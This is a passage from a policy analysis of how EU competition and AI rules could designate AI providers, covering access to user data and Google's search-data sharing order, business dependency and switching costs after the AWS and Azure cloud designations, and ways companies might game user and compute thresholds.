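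The leader could still be far ahead on rare subjects. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is about Maltese tax, and the same figures apply to that subject alone. The leader's billion conversations include 1 million about Maltese tax, so 60% of its answers are good. The rival's 100 million include 100,000, so 40% of its answers are good. The actual gap would be smaller if the rival's model could work out answers from tax guides or from what it had learned about other countries.

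### Evidence from web search

In the US case against Google, the court found that Google receives nine times as many search queries as all its rivals combined, and collects in 13 months as much data as Bing would gather in 17.5 years (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*).

Aurélien Mähl, who works on public policy for the search engine DuckDuckGo, cited further evidence from the trial that, of 3.7 million different phrases people typed into Google or Bing over seven days, 93% appeared only on Google, 4% only on Bing and about 3% on both. Mähl accepts that common searches are not the problem, since any search engine can find Facebook's website. DuckDuckGo hopes to receive Google's data, so it has an interest in stressing the gap.

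These figures are good evidence for the second condition, because a rival cannot learn from searches it never sees. They are weaker evidence for the first, because they do not measure how much a rival's results would improve if it had the data. Allcott and colleagues paid Google users to try Bing, which learns from far fewer searches, and many preferred to keep it. This suggests that those users could do without the advantage Google gets from its extra data, though some of the others may have gone back because Google's results were better.

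A regulator could test the first condition by having Google train the same ranking system on 10%, 50% and 100% of its search records, then asking people to rate the results without knowing which version produced them. If ratings for rare searches kept rising up to 100%, Google's scale would still be improving its product. If they levelled off at 50%, a rival with half of Google's data could match it.

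### Newcomers and synthetic data

Feedback clearly improves language models, and even a small amount can help a lot. In 2022 OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and used their work to train versions of its GPT-3 model to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original, which had 175 billion. Any well-funded rival could hire 40 contractors. However, the experiment compared some feedback with none, so regulators cannot use it to judge how much the billionth conversation adds.

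The rapid growth in the number of language-model developers suggests that newcomers don't need a popular assistant. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding. DeepSeek relied heavily on reinforcement learning with problems whose answers a computer could check, which doesn't require user data. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had also trained on the output of OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek obtained a substitute for OpenAI's data by querying those models.

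Anthropic's position in coding is harder to interpret. Claude is almost as popular as ChatGPT among the people in Zou's survey who use AI for coding, so Anthropic evidently did not need the largest user base to compete for programmers. But programmers who use Claude give Anthropic plenty of data about programming, so it may have enough data for that task. A regulator that compared the two companies' total conversations would miss this possibility.

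Synthetic data, which models generate themselves, works best where a computer can check the result. In programming, for example, developers can produce millions of practice problems without any users because a computer can test each solution. A computer cannot check whether a restaurant recommendation led to a good dinner, so user feedback is likely to stay valuable in shopping, travel and local services, where businesses most need an assistant to reach customers.

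### The order to share Google's search data

In March 2024, Google began to license an anonymised dataset of rankings, queries, clicks and views to comply with the DMA's duty to share search data. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that each quarter's file for the European Economic Area had about 30 billion rows and that the data was on average 4.5 months old when a buyer received it. It also reports that Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed those exact words in the previous 13 months.

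Google's filter removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries from the search data it offered rivals, according to the European Commission. The filter removed a smaller share of all searches because it kept the popular queries. Rivals can observe popular queries themselves but lack the rare ones. Google also excluded AI chatbots from the offer, and hardly any rivals accepted it.

The Commission's decision of 16 July 2026 replaced Google's filter. Google no longer has to find 30 people who typed the same words, so an unusual combination of common words can stay in the dataset. Instead, each user must belong to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* notes that the April draft had set this minimum at 50. Google must still delete direct identifiers, exact times, very long queries,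 and queries with rare terms such as full names or street addresses.

The final version also allows at most three consecutive searches by the same person to stay linked. Wolters Kluwer illustrates the danger of longer sequences with a 2006 case in which journalists identified people from search records that AOL had released as anonymous.

AI chatbots may receive the data if they have a search function and meet the same conditions as other search engines:

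- at least 50,000 average monthly users of the search service in the EU over the past year;
- two years of service in the EU or, for a company less than two years old, more than €50 million in investment;
- an independent audit before the data arrives, another within six months, and one every year after that.

The Commission can also bar companies on security grounds. Under the final rules, recipients may use the data for up to five years to interpret queries, rank websites and decide which pages to index. The provider of a chatbot such as ChatGPT can use the data to find better sources for its answers, but not to train general-purpose models, build advertising profiles or systematically copy Google's results. In June, before the Commission had settled these limits, *Google, Apple need to preserve AI assistant choice, senior EU official says* (Crofts, 2026) described the data as a way for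 other companies to train their AI services.

The price of the data must reflect Google's extra costs of sharing it, plus a reasonable return. Google may charge an additional margin to a search engine that meets the gatekeeper thresholds, as ChatGPT could by the end of 2027. Wolters Kluwer warns that a price based on costs leaves Google little to gain from sales, which gives it a strong incentive to delay or degrade the data. It also criticises the lack of access while the price is unsettled, and thinks the investment condition could shut out good start-ups with little capital.

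Google appealed against the EU's data-sharing order in September 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* quotes Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, who said the decision would force it to share "people's private search history without sufficient anonymisation". The Commission says that Google will share neither account information nor search histories. The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google has also asked the court to suspend the order. If Google did not comply, the Commission would have to open a separate investigation before it could fine the company, because these proceedings only specify how to meet a duty.

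### When users refuse to share

Article 5(2) of the DMA also requires gatekeepers to get a person's consent before combining data from a designated service with data from their other services. The European Commission's April 2026 review found that more than 45% of users withhold consent at some gatekeepers, and that refusal rates reach 90% in some situations. These figures cover particular companies and consent screens, so they do not give an average. Apple and Booking show no such screens because they consider that none of their data flows require them.

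Users' refusal to let a gatekeeper combine their data may matter less for training a model than for personalizing an assistant. If 45 million of a gatekeeper's 100 million users refuse, it can still combine the data of the other 55 million, and the lost data might make little difference to a model trained on what remains. But an assistant cannot draw on the email or location history of someone who has refused, so it starts with no more personal data about them than a rival's assistant does.

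People may respond differently to a consent request when it comes from an assistant. Someone who refuses to let a company combine their data for advertising may agree to let its assistant read their email if that saves an hour a week. The Commission says the design of a consent screen can also significantly affect whether people consent. It plans to assess how Article 5(2) applies to new services, including AI services, as gatekeepers launch them. OpenAI and Anthropic are not gatekeepers, so it does not bind them.

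### Can access to data trigger designation?

The DMA can set a threshold of 45 million users because regulators broadly agree on what a user is, but data has no agreed unit. A threshold based on volume would measure the wrong thing, since Google's first dataset had 30 billion rows a quarter and was of little use to rivals. The share of queries that only one company sees would be better, as in the US trial, but calculating it takes records from several competitors. It would also be harder to apply to chatbots, because people rarely phrase a long request the same way.

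Public information about providers' access to data is scarce. OpenAI publishes how many people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function, but outsiders cannot see how many conversations the company trains on or how much those conversations improve its models. The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, but this summary describes the sources in general terms and does not show how much user conversations improve a model.

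A regulator would therefore depend on what companies disclose, even where it already has strong powers. Under the search-data order, recipients must pass outside audits, but Mähl complains that no outside auditor checks the filters and costs that Google reports. The Commission will review some of this information, but it will start from Google's figures. A numerical data threshold would require similar checks on every company that might exceed it, including companies that have no duties yet.

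Data access is better suited to an investigation, where the authority can demand records and order tests. The DMA's qualitative route already covers advantages from data, and Germany's Section 19a makes access to data one of its five factors without setting an amount. Under both, the authority should identify a task for which the provider's data still improves its results, then check whether rivals could buy, copy or generate a substitute. Google's records of rare searches are the strongest candidate for meeting this test. The evidence on chatbot conversations is too thin to justify designating a provider on that basis.

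## Ecosystem dependency as an indicator

Ecosystem dependency is how much other firms would suffer if a provider raised its price, changed its terms or cut them off. A travel site whose chatbot runs on one company's model depends heavily on that company if a replacement would take six months, but hardly at all if the site could switch in an afternoon. A provider with thousands of business customers can therefore have little power over any of them.

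### When a customer moves

A business moves to a rival only if its gain over the period it plans for is larger than the cost of switching:

G × T > S

G is the monthly gain from a lower price or a better product, T is the number of months the business plans ahead, and S is the one-off switching cost.

Suppose a firm sells contract-checking software built on one provider's model, for which it pays €40,000 a month. A rival provider offers an equally good model for €30,000. Switching would cost the firm €150,000: €60,000 to rewrite its instructions to the model and test the new answers, €40,000 to train a customised version again, and €50,000 to reconnect the model to its other software.

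| Months the firm plans ahead | Total saving from moving | What the firm does | Highest monthly price at which it would stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | €60,000 | Stays | €55,000 |
| 12 | €120,000 | Stays | €42,500 |
| 24 | €240,000 | Moves | €36,250 |

The last column is the rival's price plus the switching cost spread over the planning period. A firm that plans one year ahead would accept a price 42% higher than an equally good rival's.

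Fast progress in AI can both increase and reduce a firm's dependency on its provider. A firm that expects to change models again in six months has little time to recover the cost of moving, so it will tolerate a higher price from its current provider. But better rivals also appear more often. If the rival's model brought in another €20,000 of profit a month, the firm would gain €180,000 in six months and would move.

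Losing access is much worse than a price rise, because the firm can't keep the old system running while it builds the new one. If the move took three months and the firm lost €200,000 of sales a month, it would lose €600,000 on top of the €150,000. In June 2025, the chief executive of Windsurf, a coding tool that relied on Anthropic's Claude models, said Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to several of those models with less than five days' notice, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company. Windsurf kept going by buying some capacity from other suppliers and offering Google's Gemini at a discount.

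Low prices are weak evidence that customers are free to leave. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) applies to AI a pattern economists call "invest then harvest", in which companies charge little to win customers and more once leaving has become expensive. In August 2025 the US government's purchasing agency obtained ChatGPT and Claude for $1 per agency and Gemini for $0.47, according to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026). It is not known whether price rises will follow.

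### How the Commission designated AWS and Azure

The clearest official use of dependency as an indicator is the designation of AWS and Azure. No cloud provider notified the Commission in 2023. Kirkwood relays one explanation, that cloud providers mostly contract with companies, which makes individual users hard to count.

On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into both services, using its power to designate a company that does not meet the thresholds. The European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) describes a third investigation, opened at the same time, into whether the DMA can deal with unfair practices in the cloud. The Dutch competition authority joined the investigating team. On 25 June 2026 the Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that it provisionally favoured designation, and on 8 December it designated both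 services.

Apple's iPadOS had also missed the thresholds, but only narrowly. According to *Clouded Judgment* (2026), a critical brief from the law and economics think tank ICLE, iPadOS had about eleven times the required number of business users and was close to the threshold for end users. AWS and Azure met neither user threshold, so the Commission had to base its case on their market position and their customers' dependence on them.

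The Commission's main reasons were the two providers' size, their long leadership and the proprietary technology that makes them hard to leave. It also said that their range of services can make businesses dependent on them, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026). The claim of nearly two decades of leadership fits AWS, which opened in 2006, better than Azure, which opened in 2010. A shop that rents only storage can copy its files to another provider, but one that has written its software around Amazon's own database has to rewrite it first. Proprietary technology raises S in the switching condition.

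The European Commission added that heavy investment in AI reinforces this. In *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), it called the two companies' AI tools and partnerships "a decisive factor in cloud procurement" and found that they seemed to keep much of the new demand for themselves. This is plausible because a customer whose records are already in Azure will find it easiest to run an AI model there, and will then have to move whatever it builds around that model if it leaves.

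The duties mostly concern customers' ability to leave a provider. According to Faisal's *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (2026), a Commission official said the companies will have to make data portable and may not impose disproportionate conditions, such as financial penalties, on customers who end their contracts. Ribera, the competition commissioner, said cloud providers might later have to make their services work with rivals' services.

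### The objections

Amazon called the decision wrong on the facts and the law and said it would go to court. Its associate general counsel, Andrew DeVore, wrote that the designation could deter investment in infrastructure and make cloud and AI services more expensive in Europe. The company had also objected in June that the EU already regulates cloud switching through the Data Act, according to ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks ‘deterring European investment and innovation’*. That act requires cloud providers of any size to help customers move.

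ICLE's more basic objection is that a gatekeeper has to stand between businesses and their customers, as an app store does, whereas cloud computing is something a business buys to make its product. It argues that electricity is just as important, but people don't call power companies gatekeepers. ICLE accepts that the DMA allows designation because it lists cloud computing, but says the Commission must show that providers are bottlenecks and has mostly shown that they are large.

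Importance alone is not enough for designation. A shop needs electricity, but it can change its power supplier without rewiring the building. If the Commission can show that leaving AWS means rebuilding a large part of a customer's software, it has shown a dependency that does not exist with electricity suppliers. The EU's courts will probably have to decide whether that dependency makes AWS a *gateway* to the customer's own customers.

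ICLE argues that the cloud market is open to competition. AWS's worldwide share fell from about 32% in 2021 to 28% in early 2026, while Microsoft's rose to 21% and Google's to 14%. Quality-adjusted prices fell for years. Large providers have dropped or sharply cut the fees they charge customers to move data elsewhere. In a 2026 survey of 753 cloud decision-makers, 83% ran workloads on AWS and 79% on Azure, so many must use both.

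The survey is weaker evidence because using several clouds does not mean that a company can easily move a task from one to another. ICLE itself notes that British regulators found companies often put different tasks on different clouds. A bank that keeps its payroll on Azure and its website on AWS may find it hard to move either. ICLE replies that providers still compete for each new task, and that this protects existing customers too. But it protects them only where a provider has to offer new and existing customers the same terms, and large customers negotiate their own.

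Britain's CMA also investigated AWS and Microsoft, and concluded in July 2025 that both had significant and entrenched market power in the cloud. It nonetheless accepted voluntary commitments from them in March 2026. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October the companies had dropped their fees for moving data and begun connecting their data centres to rivals'. The CMA still wants it to be easier to manage logins across clouds and to build systems that can move between them. The European Commission complained about proprietary features in these same areas, so the voluntary approach has so far removed only the simplest barrier to switching.

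Microsoft objects mainly to the Commission's omission of Google Cloud. It says Google is growing faster than Amazon or Microsoft, and that ignoring "the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini" could distort competition. *OMI Applauds EU Decision To Appoint Amazon and Microsoft As Cloud Gatekeepers*, from Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, welcomes the two designations and also calls for an investigation of Google. The Commission could defend leaving Google out by pointing to its smaller share and shorter period near the top. But the DMA sets no market share at which a cloud provider becomes a gatekeeper, and ICLE expects the companies to argue in court that the line is arbitrary. The argument about AI investment applies to Google at least as well, because Google develops its own leading models while Azure and AWS rely heavily on OpenAI's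 and Anthropic's.

### Could the same reasoning reach model providers?

A model sold through an API resembles a cloud service in that people who use products built on it usually have no dealings with its provider. The Commission accepted that such a service can still be an important gateway when it designated AWS and Azure. If the courts agree, a model provider could not escape designation simply because end users don't know whose model they are using. The Commission would still have to place the model in one of the DMA's categories, and cloud computing is an awkward fit.

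Long leadership would be much harder to show. Anthropic's share of what businesses spend on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27% and Google's rose from 7% to 21%. Costa, who reports these figures, warns that they come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. In a separate panel of about 1,000 companies, roughly 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic. The sources disagree about who leads, whereas AWS's lead has been clear for most of its existence. The case for designating a model provider would therefore rest on lock-in, or on a forecast that its lead will last.

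### How businesses divide their spending

Most large companies buy from several model developers. In January 2026, Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at the world's 2,000 largest companies. Of these executives, 81% said their firms were using or testing models from at least three developers, up from 68% in 2025. However, few companies leave a provider. According to Menlo Ventures, 11% of business teams changed provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a company they already used.

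Costa concludes that businesses treat the developers as complements, buying each one's models for the tasks they do best. If that is right, multi-homing protects them less than the 81% suggests. A firm that writes code with Claude and summarises long reports with Gemini has two suppliers but only one for each task, like the bank with two clouds. It could still switch faster than a firm with one supplier, because it has already signed a contract with the second developer and checked its security.

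Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, first built its product entirely on OpenAI's models. In 2025 it found that several other models beat its original system on its own legal tests, and it now sends each task to whichever developer's model suits that task. JPMorgan built an internal AI portal for more than 200,000 employees to avoid being tied to one provider, while Morgan Stanley chose to work closely with OpenAI alone. These companies have many engineers, and Costa's data come mostly from the United States, so both are a poor guide to a small European firm that has built one product on one model.

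Developers who buy through OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, can switch models with very little effort, so their behaviour shows what customers do when S is close to zero. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examines the site from January to April 2025. Two popular coding apps each used models from several companies. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta did not obviously drop. Claude kept its customers although Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released a month later, scored higher on a coding test and cost $1.25 per million input tokens against Claude's $3.

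Lock-in is an unlikely explanation because switching was easy. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the test missed, it may have worked better with particular coding tools, or customers may have liked the brand. The same caution applies to a study cited in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which found that closed models, which only their developers and partners can offer, handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open models that reached about 90% of their performance. The paper takes this as a sign of switching costs, but a programmer may reasonably pay eight times as much for a model that makes fewer mistakes if each mistake takes an hour to fix.

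These data mostly reflect programming, which grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half later in the year, according to *State of AI* (2026). Companies that run a customer-service system through a direct contract with one provider may behave differently, and they are the most likely to find switching expensive.

Open models give customers another way to leave a provider, because several companies can host the same model. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, examined request logs from AI Ping, a service that monitors model hosts, for the last quarter of 2025. Five families of models accounted for 87.4% of demand, and customers went on using old versions after newer ones came out. The same model also differed between hosts in price, speed and reliability, so although moving to another host is easier than changing model,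 a careful firm would still test the new service first.

### What ties a business to a model

A firm switching to a new model can copy its prompts, the instructions it gives a model, in seconds. Checking that the new model follows them as reliably as the old one did takes time. A firm without systematic tests has to write them before it can compare the two models, so how hard it is to switch depends partly on the firm's own testing practices.

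Fine-tuning makes it harder for a firm to switch providers. When a firm trains a customised version of a closed model, the provider normally keeps the parameters. The firm can reuse its training examples on another model, but it pays for the training and testing again.

Agents create new dependencies on a provider because they work through other software. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that providers use different formats for connecting a model to outside tools, so changing provider means adapting those connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, reduces this work, though logins and some other features still vary. Agents also build up memories and searchable document collections on the provider's servers, and these can be expensive to export. The paper concludes that switching can become harder even as token prices fall.

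Long agent sessions tie customers to a provider less strongly. Providers store a processed copy of a conversation for a time and charge much less to read it again, whereas a new provider has to process the whole conversation. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) describes an experiment that sent the same 200,000-token history to a DeepSeek model that had it stored and a Qwen model that did not. The Qwen request cost about 26 times as much, but 44% less than sending the history to DeepSeek for the first time, so the customer lost only a discount by switching. A business can mostly avoid this loss by finishing its current conversations with the old provider and starting new ones elsewhere.

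Contracts can tie a business to a model through its cloud provider. If a firm has promised to spend €2 million a year with Microsoft in return for a discount, buying a model through Azure may count toward that total, unlike buying the same model elsewhere. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, said such discounts were an obstacle to switching clouds when it referred the market to the CMA in 2023, according to ICLE.

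Firms can lower these costs in advance. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), which models a provider that can shut out the firms it supplies, notes that many businesses now put a layer of software between their products and the models so that they can send requests to any of several providers. Suppose the contract-checking firm had spent €50,000 on such a layer, cutting the cost of moving from €150,000 to €60,000. The firm would then move to save €10,000 a month even if it planned only seven months ahead. According to the paper, dependence will probably remain strongest where a product relies on one model's special features or on fine-tuning.

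The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, so a large enough price gap can overcome these ties. The evidence suggests that most businesses could leave a model provider at moderate cost, and that agents may be raising that cost. Ties to office software are probably stronger. Costa sees the pressure from Microsoft's and Google's bundles mainly in office software and less in the sale of models. In October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, and it wants to check early on whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot.

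### AI companies' own dependence on the cloud

Model developers need large amounts of computing power to train models and a constant supply to answer requests, and they rent much of it from companies that sell competing AI products. ICLE reports that developers commonly use several clouds and that most of their partnerships with cloud providers are not exclusive. OpenAI, for example, committed in October 2025 to buying $250 billion of Azure services and signed a $38 billion contract with AWS days later.

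Large developers have some bargaining power because cloud providers need popular models to attract customers. Amazon, for example, would lose business if Anthropic's models disappeared from AWS. A start-up with a little-known model has no such leverage, and suddenly losing cloud access would stop its service within minutes. Moving a large training system to a provider with different chips can also take months, since engineers have to adapt the code. New specialised providers offer an alternative, though ICLE puts their share of the cloud market at only about 5%.

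The December designations could help, because the DMA's ban on using business customers' data to compete with them will cover AI developers that rent cloud services from Amazon or Microsoft. Developers that rent from Google have no equivalent protection under the DMA because Google Cloud is not a designated service, even though Google's Gemini competes directly with many of its cloud customers. This gap is a better reason to investigate Google Cloud than the service's growth rate.

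Customers can still depend on a model developer that itself depends on a cloud provider. If AWS raised its prices, a developer with locked-in customers could pass on much of the increase, while one whose customers could leave would have to absorb it.

### Measuring dependency

A regulator could collect four measures, mostly from billing records and from customers.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Main weakness |
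|---|---|---|
| Single-supplier share | Customers that buy at least 90% of what they need for a task from one provider, divided by all customers with that task | Some could leave easily and choose not to |
| Cost and time of past migrations | The median amount of money and number of months that customers spent on moving | Leaves out firms that found moving too expensive |
| Response to price rises | The share of sales a provider lost after raising its price | The product may have improved at the same time |
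| Response to outages | The share of customers that switched to another provider while the service was down | Identifies firms with a backup, not those that could build one |

The regulator has to measure the single-supplier share separately for each task. Suppose a company spends €700,000 a year on Claude for coding, €200,000 on Gemini for documents and €100,000 on ChatGPT for general office work. In a survey, it would count as a firm with three suppliers, although it has only one for each kind of work. The regulator should also weight the share by spending, or thousands of tiny accounts would outweigh the few customers that provide most of the revenue.

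Past migrations give a direct estimate of S, but the firms that moved are probably those that could do so cheaply. A regulator should therefore also ask firms that considered moving but stayed how much they expected it to cost, and compare their estimates with what similar firms paid. It should record migration time separately, because the damage to a firm cut off by its provider depends on how long it takes to move.

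Price rises that lose few customers are the best evidence of power. A rise pays off if the provider loses less than this share of its sales:

r ÷ (r + m)

A provider can lose up to r/(r + m) of its sales before a price rise leaves it worse off, where r is the price rise and m is the profit margin on each sale before the rise, both as shares of the old price. A provider with a 60% margin that raises its price by 10% can therefore lose up to 10 ÷ 70, or about 14%, of its sales. Losing only 3% would show that most customers had no better option, or that leaving was too difficult or expensive. The regulator would also need the migration figures to tell which explanation applied.

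Estimating how demand for a model responds to price is hard because, as Fradkin notes, it requires price changes within one model, and developers tend to replace a model instead of raising its price. Retirements offer a substitute test. When a provider withdraws an old model, its customers have to test a new one whichever company they choose, which removes much of the usual cost of switching providers. If far more customers go to rivals at that point than in an ordinary month, switching costs had probably been keeping them from leaving. If hardly any leave, they probably prefer the provider or are tied to it by something other than testing, such as a contract.

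Outages show what happens when access stops without warning. According to Kirkwood, a Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November 2026 disrupted government services, healthcare, schools and policing. After a similar outage at a model provider, a regulator could ask routing services and large customers how many requests they sent to another company's model within the first hour, and what happened to the rest.

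## How each test can be gamed

Most of the figures used in these tests come from companies that have a reason to keep them low. A provider that expects heavier duties above a threshold can stay below it, appear to stay below it, or argue that the threshold applies to something else. How often companies will try this depends on how much the duties cost and how likely a regulator is to detect it.

### When gaming pays

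A company gains from distorting an indicator if:

(1 − p) × D > A + p × F

D is the cost of the duties the company hopes to avoid, A is the cost of the avoidance itself, F is the fine it risks, and p is the probability that the regulator imposes the duties anyway. The company spends A either way but saves D only with probability 1 − p.

Suppose an AI company has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion. The duties would cost it €200 million, and getting below the threshold would cost €30 million.

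| What the company does | Maximum fine | Gaming pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfully changes its product | None | 85% |
| Gives misleading user figures under the DMA | 1% of turnover (€100 million) | 57% |
| Breaks the AI Act's rules for model providers | 3% of turnover (€300 million) | 34% |

*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (Wilson Sonsini, 2026) gives the AI Act's maximum fine as 3%. A company that can lawfully try to avoid the duties should therefore do so, even if it will probably fail.

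Companies respond to thresholds. Several French labour rules start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees, and France has far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. An AI company can respond in four ways, and usually only a real change affects the power or danger the law targets.

| Response | What an AI company might do | Effect on its power or its model's danger |
|---|---|---|
| Real change | Drop a feature, turn businesses away or train a smaller model | Usually reduces it |
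| Reporting | Leave people who are not logged in out of its user count | None |
| Structure | Split one assistant into several apps | Little or none |
| Legal label | Describe an assistant that books travel as a writing tool | None |

A real change can still hurt people. When Meta removed sellers from Facebook Marketplace, fewer businesses depended on it, but those sellers lost their customers there. ICLE warns that companies may also avoid features or growth that could trigger an unclear criterion. For example, a provider might leave a booking function out of its European chatbot because the function would make the chatbot a virtual assistant.

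### Splitting a service

Only a company near a user threshold can realistically stay below it. ChatGPT's search function is already far above it, but a provider with 48 million users could, for example, divide its service into parts that each fall below the threshold.

In 2023, Apple told the Commission that Safari was three browsers, one each for the iPhone, the iPad and the Mac, and that only the iPhone version met the thresholds. The Commission decided that people use all three for the same purpose, and cited Apple's marketing line, "Same Safari. Different device." It also rejected Apple's claim that it ran five separate App Stores. But the Commission treated the iPad's operating system as separate from the iPhone's, so it needed an investigation to designate iPadOS.

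A company cannot split a service by country, according to Christophe Carugati's *The difficulty of designating gatekeepers under the EU Digital Markets Act* (Bruegel, 2023). It can claim to run two services of the same type if people use them for different purposes, but the DMA does not define "different purposes". The paper suggests counting services as separate if they perform different tasks or if people can use each without the other. The second condition would have helped Apple, since people can use Safari on a Mac without owning an iPhone.

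AI assistants would be easy to split under a test that counts users separately for each purpose. Suppose a provider has 30 million EU users for its chat app, 20 million for an office assistant and 10 million for a coding tool, and nobody uses more than one. Together they have 60 million users, which is above the 45 million threshold, but none passes it alone. All three may run on the same model and share the same accounts, but people do use them for different purposes, such as programming and planning a holiday.

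Article 13 of the DMA, the main defence against splitting, forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to circumvent the thresholds, whether by contractual, commercial, technical or other means. The Commission can demand information as soon as it suspects a split. If it recognises one, it adds the users together again and can designate the company anyway.

The rule has three limits. It depends on the company's purpose, and an AI provider usually has a commercial reason, such as stricter security, to sell a separate office product. It covers only splitting, so it does not easily cover what Meta did on Marketplace, where it capped listings and removed sellers without splitting anything. And it protects the numerical thresholds but not the list of core platform services, so a company that redesigns its chatbot to fall outside every category does not break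 it.

### Counting fewer people

A company can also count fewer of its users without splitting its service. The best-documented disputes over user counts come from the Digital Services Act, which uses the same 45 million threshold but counts users differently.

Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, reported more than 83 million monthly users in the EU. It argued that only about 31 million should count, because the Act covers marketplaces and Zalando sold most of the goods itself. It based the lower figure on independent sellers' share of its sales. The General Court rejected this argument in September 2025. Because Zalando could not show which users had seen independent sellers' offers, the Commission could count them all. This rule is useful for AI products because it removes the advantage of keeping poor records. A provider that claims only some of its users used the search function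 would have to show which ones.

Telegram's case is less settled. In February 2024 it said it had 41 million users in the EU, four million below the threshold. In its next update, in August, it gave no number and said only that it had significantly fewer than 45 million. The Commission's scientists were reportedly checking the figures. Telegram counts only people who use its public features, such as channels, because the Act's strictest rules do not cover private messaging. Outsiders can estimate how many Europeans have the app, but only Telegram can see how many opened a public channel. A figure just under the threshold is not proof of manipulation by itself, and too few services are near 45 million for a regulator to look for a suspicious cluster, as economists did with French firms.

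The Commission can override the user figure a company reports. It designated Pornhub in December 2023 even though the site's owner had reported only 33 million users. But the Commission had evidence from outside the company, which is harder to get for an assistant that people use mainly through an app.

A chatbot provider has the most room to adjust its user count when people use the service without logging in. Suppose an assistant has 36 million signed-in users and is also used on 16 million devices where nobody has signed in. Some of those devices belong to people who are signed in elsewhere, and the provider has to estimate how many. It would count 47.2 million users if it assumed 30%, and 42.4 million if it assumed 60%. Neither assumption is obviously dishonest, and a regulator could choose between them only by studying a sample of real users.

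The definition of an active user can affect the count as much as assumptions do. Carugati recommended leaving out people who are inactive for most of the year because they inflate the monthly average. Suppose 42 million people use an assistant every month and another 60 million use it in just one month each, spread evenly over the year. The monthly average is 47 million with the occasional users and 42 million without them. A regulator would have a reason to count occasional users, because they may be the hardest for businesses to reach elsewhere.

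The number of business users is easier to reduce than the number of end users. A company has to pass both thresholds to meet the test, so it can escape by staying below either one. Meta could hardly turn away tens of millions of shoppers, but it could limit who sold on Marketplace. An assistant provider could keep its number of business users down by having its agent use shops' ordinary websites instead of inviting shops to build apps. Many providers will do this anyway because it is convenient, so the Commission would struggle to show that avoidance was the purpose.

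The financial threshold leaves less room for gaming. It uses a company's average market value over a year, and Carugati proposed using the median instead, so that a brief spike would not count. A company worth €60 billion for eight months and €120 billion for four has an average value of €80 billion, which meets the threshold, and a median of €60 billion, which does not. But the median would also be slower to catch an AI company whose value had just doubled. A private company can also postpone a funding round that would put a new price on its shares.

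### Training below the line

Reducing training compute is the most honest way to avoid the AI Act's stricter tier, because it actually lowers the quantity the threshold measures. Heim and Koessler count this as one of the main strengths of compute thresholds. With the same design and training method, a model trained with less compute is less capable and therefore less dangerous.

A developer may lose little by training below the threshold, though. Suppose it cuts a planned training run from 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to 9 × 10^24. If better training methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months, as the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024, the developer loses about six months of progress. That delay matters much more to a company competing for the best model than to one selling a cheap model for customer service. The leading developers train far above the threshold,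 so this option is mostly relevant to companies that trail them.

A developer that expects to stay below the threshold does not have to notify the European Commission. The Commission expects it to document its assumptions, but nobody checks them unless the AI Office asks. The permitted 30% margin of error therefore matters most for these developers, about whom the Commission has the least information. If the Commission finds a model that it should have been notified about, it can designate the model and fine the provider.

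The Commission's guidelines prevent several ways of gaming the compute test, but three remain. Low-precision operations, which are faster and cheaper, count in full. A developer that starts from an existing model's parameters has to include the compute used to produce them, so it cannot reset the total by renaming the model. A company that modifies a model on the original provider's behalf does not count as a separate actor.

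The first way to game the test is to move computation from training to use, because computation done while answering does not count. But the provider then pays for that computation with every answer, so the method costs popular providers more. If the extra computation costs half a cent per answer, a provider that gives 100 million answers a month pays $500,000 a month, and one that gives 10 billion pays $50 million.

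Another route is distillation, because the compute that trained the parent model does not count. Suppose a developer trains a parent with a trillion parameters, using 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and never sells it. The parent generates three trillion tokens of training text, which takes about two operations per parameter per token. The developer then trains a model with 100 billion parameters on five trillion tokens, including the parent's three trillion.

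| Item | Compute | Counts towards the smaller model? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the parent | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | No |
| Generating the text | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | Only if the text stays private |
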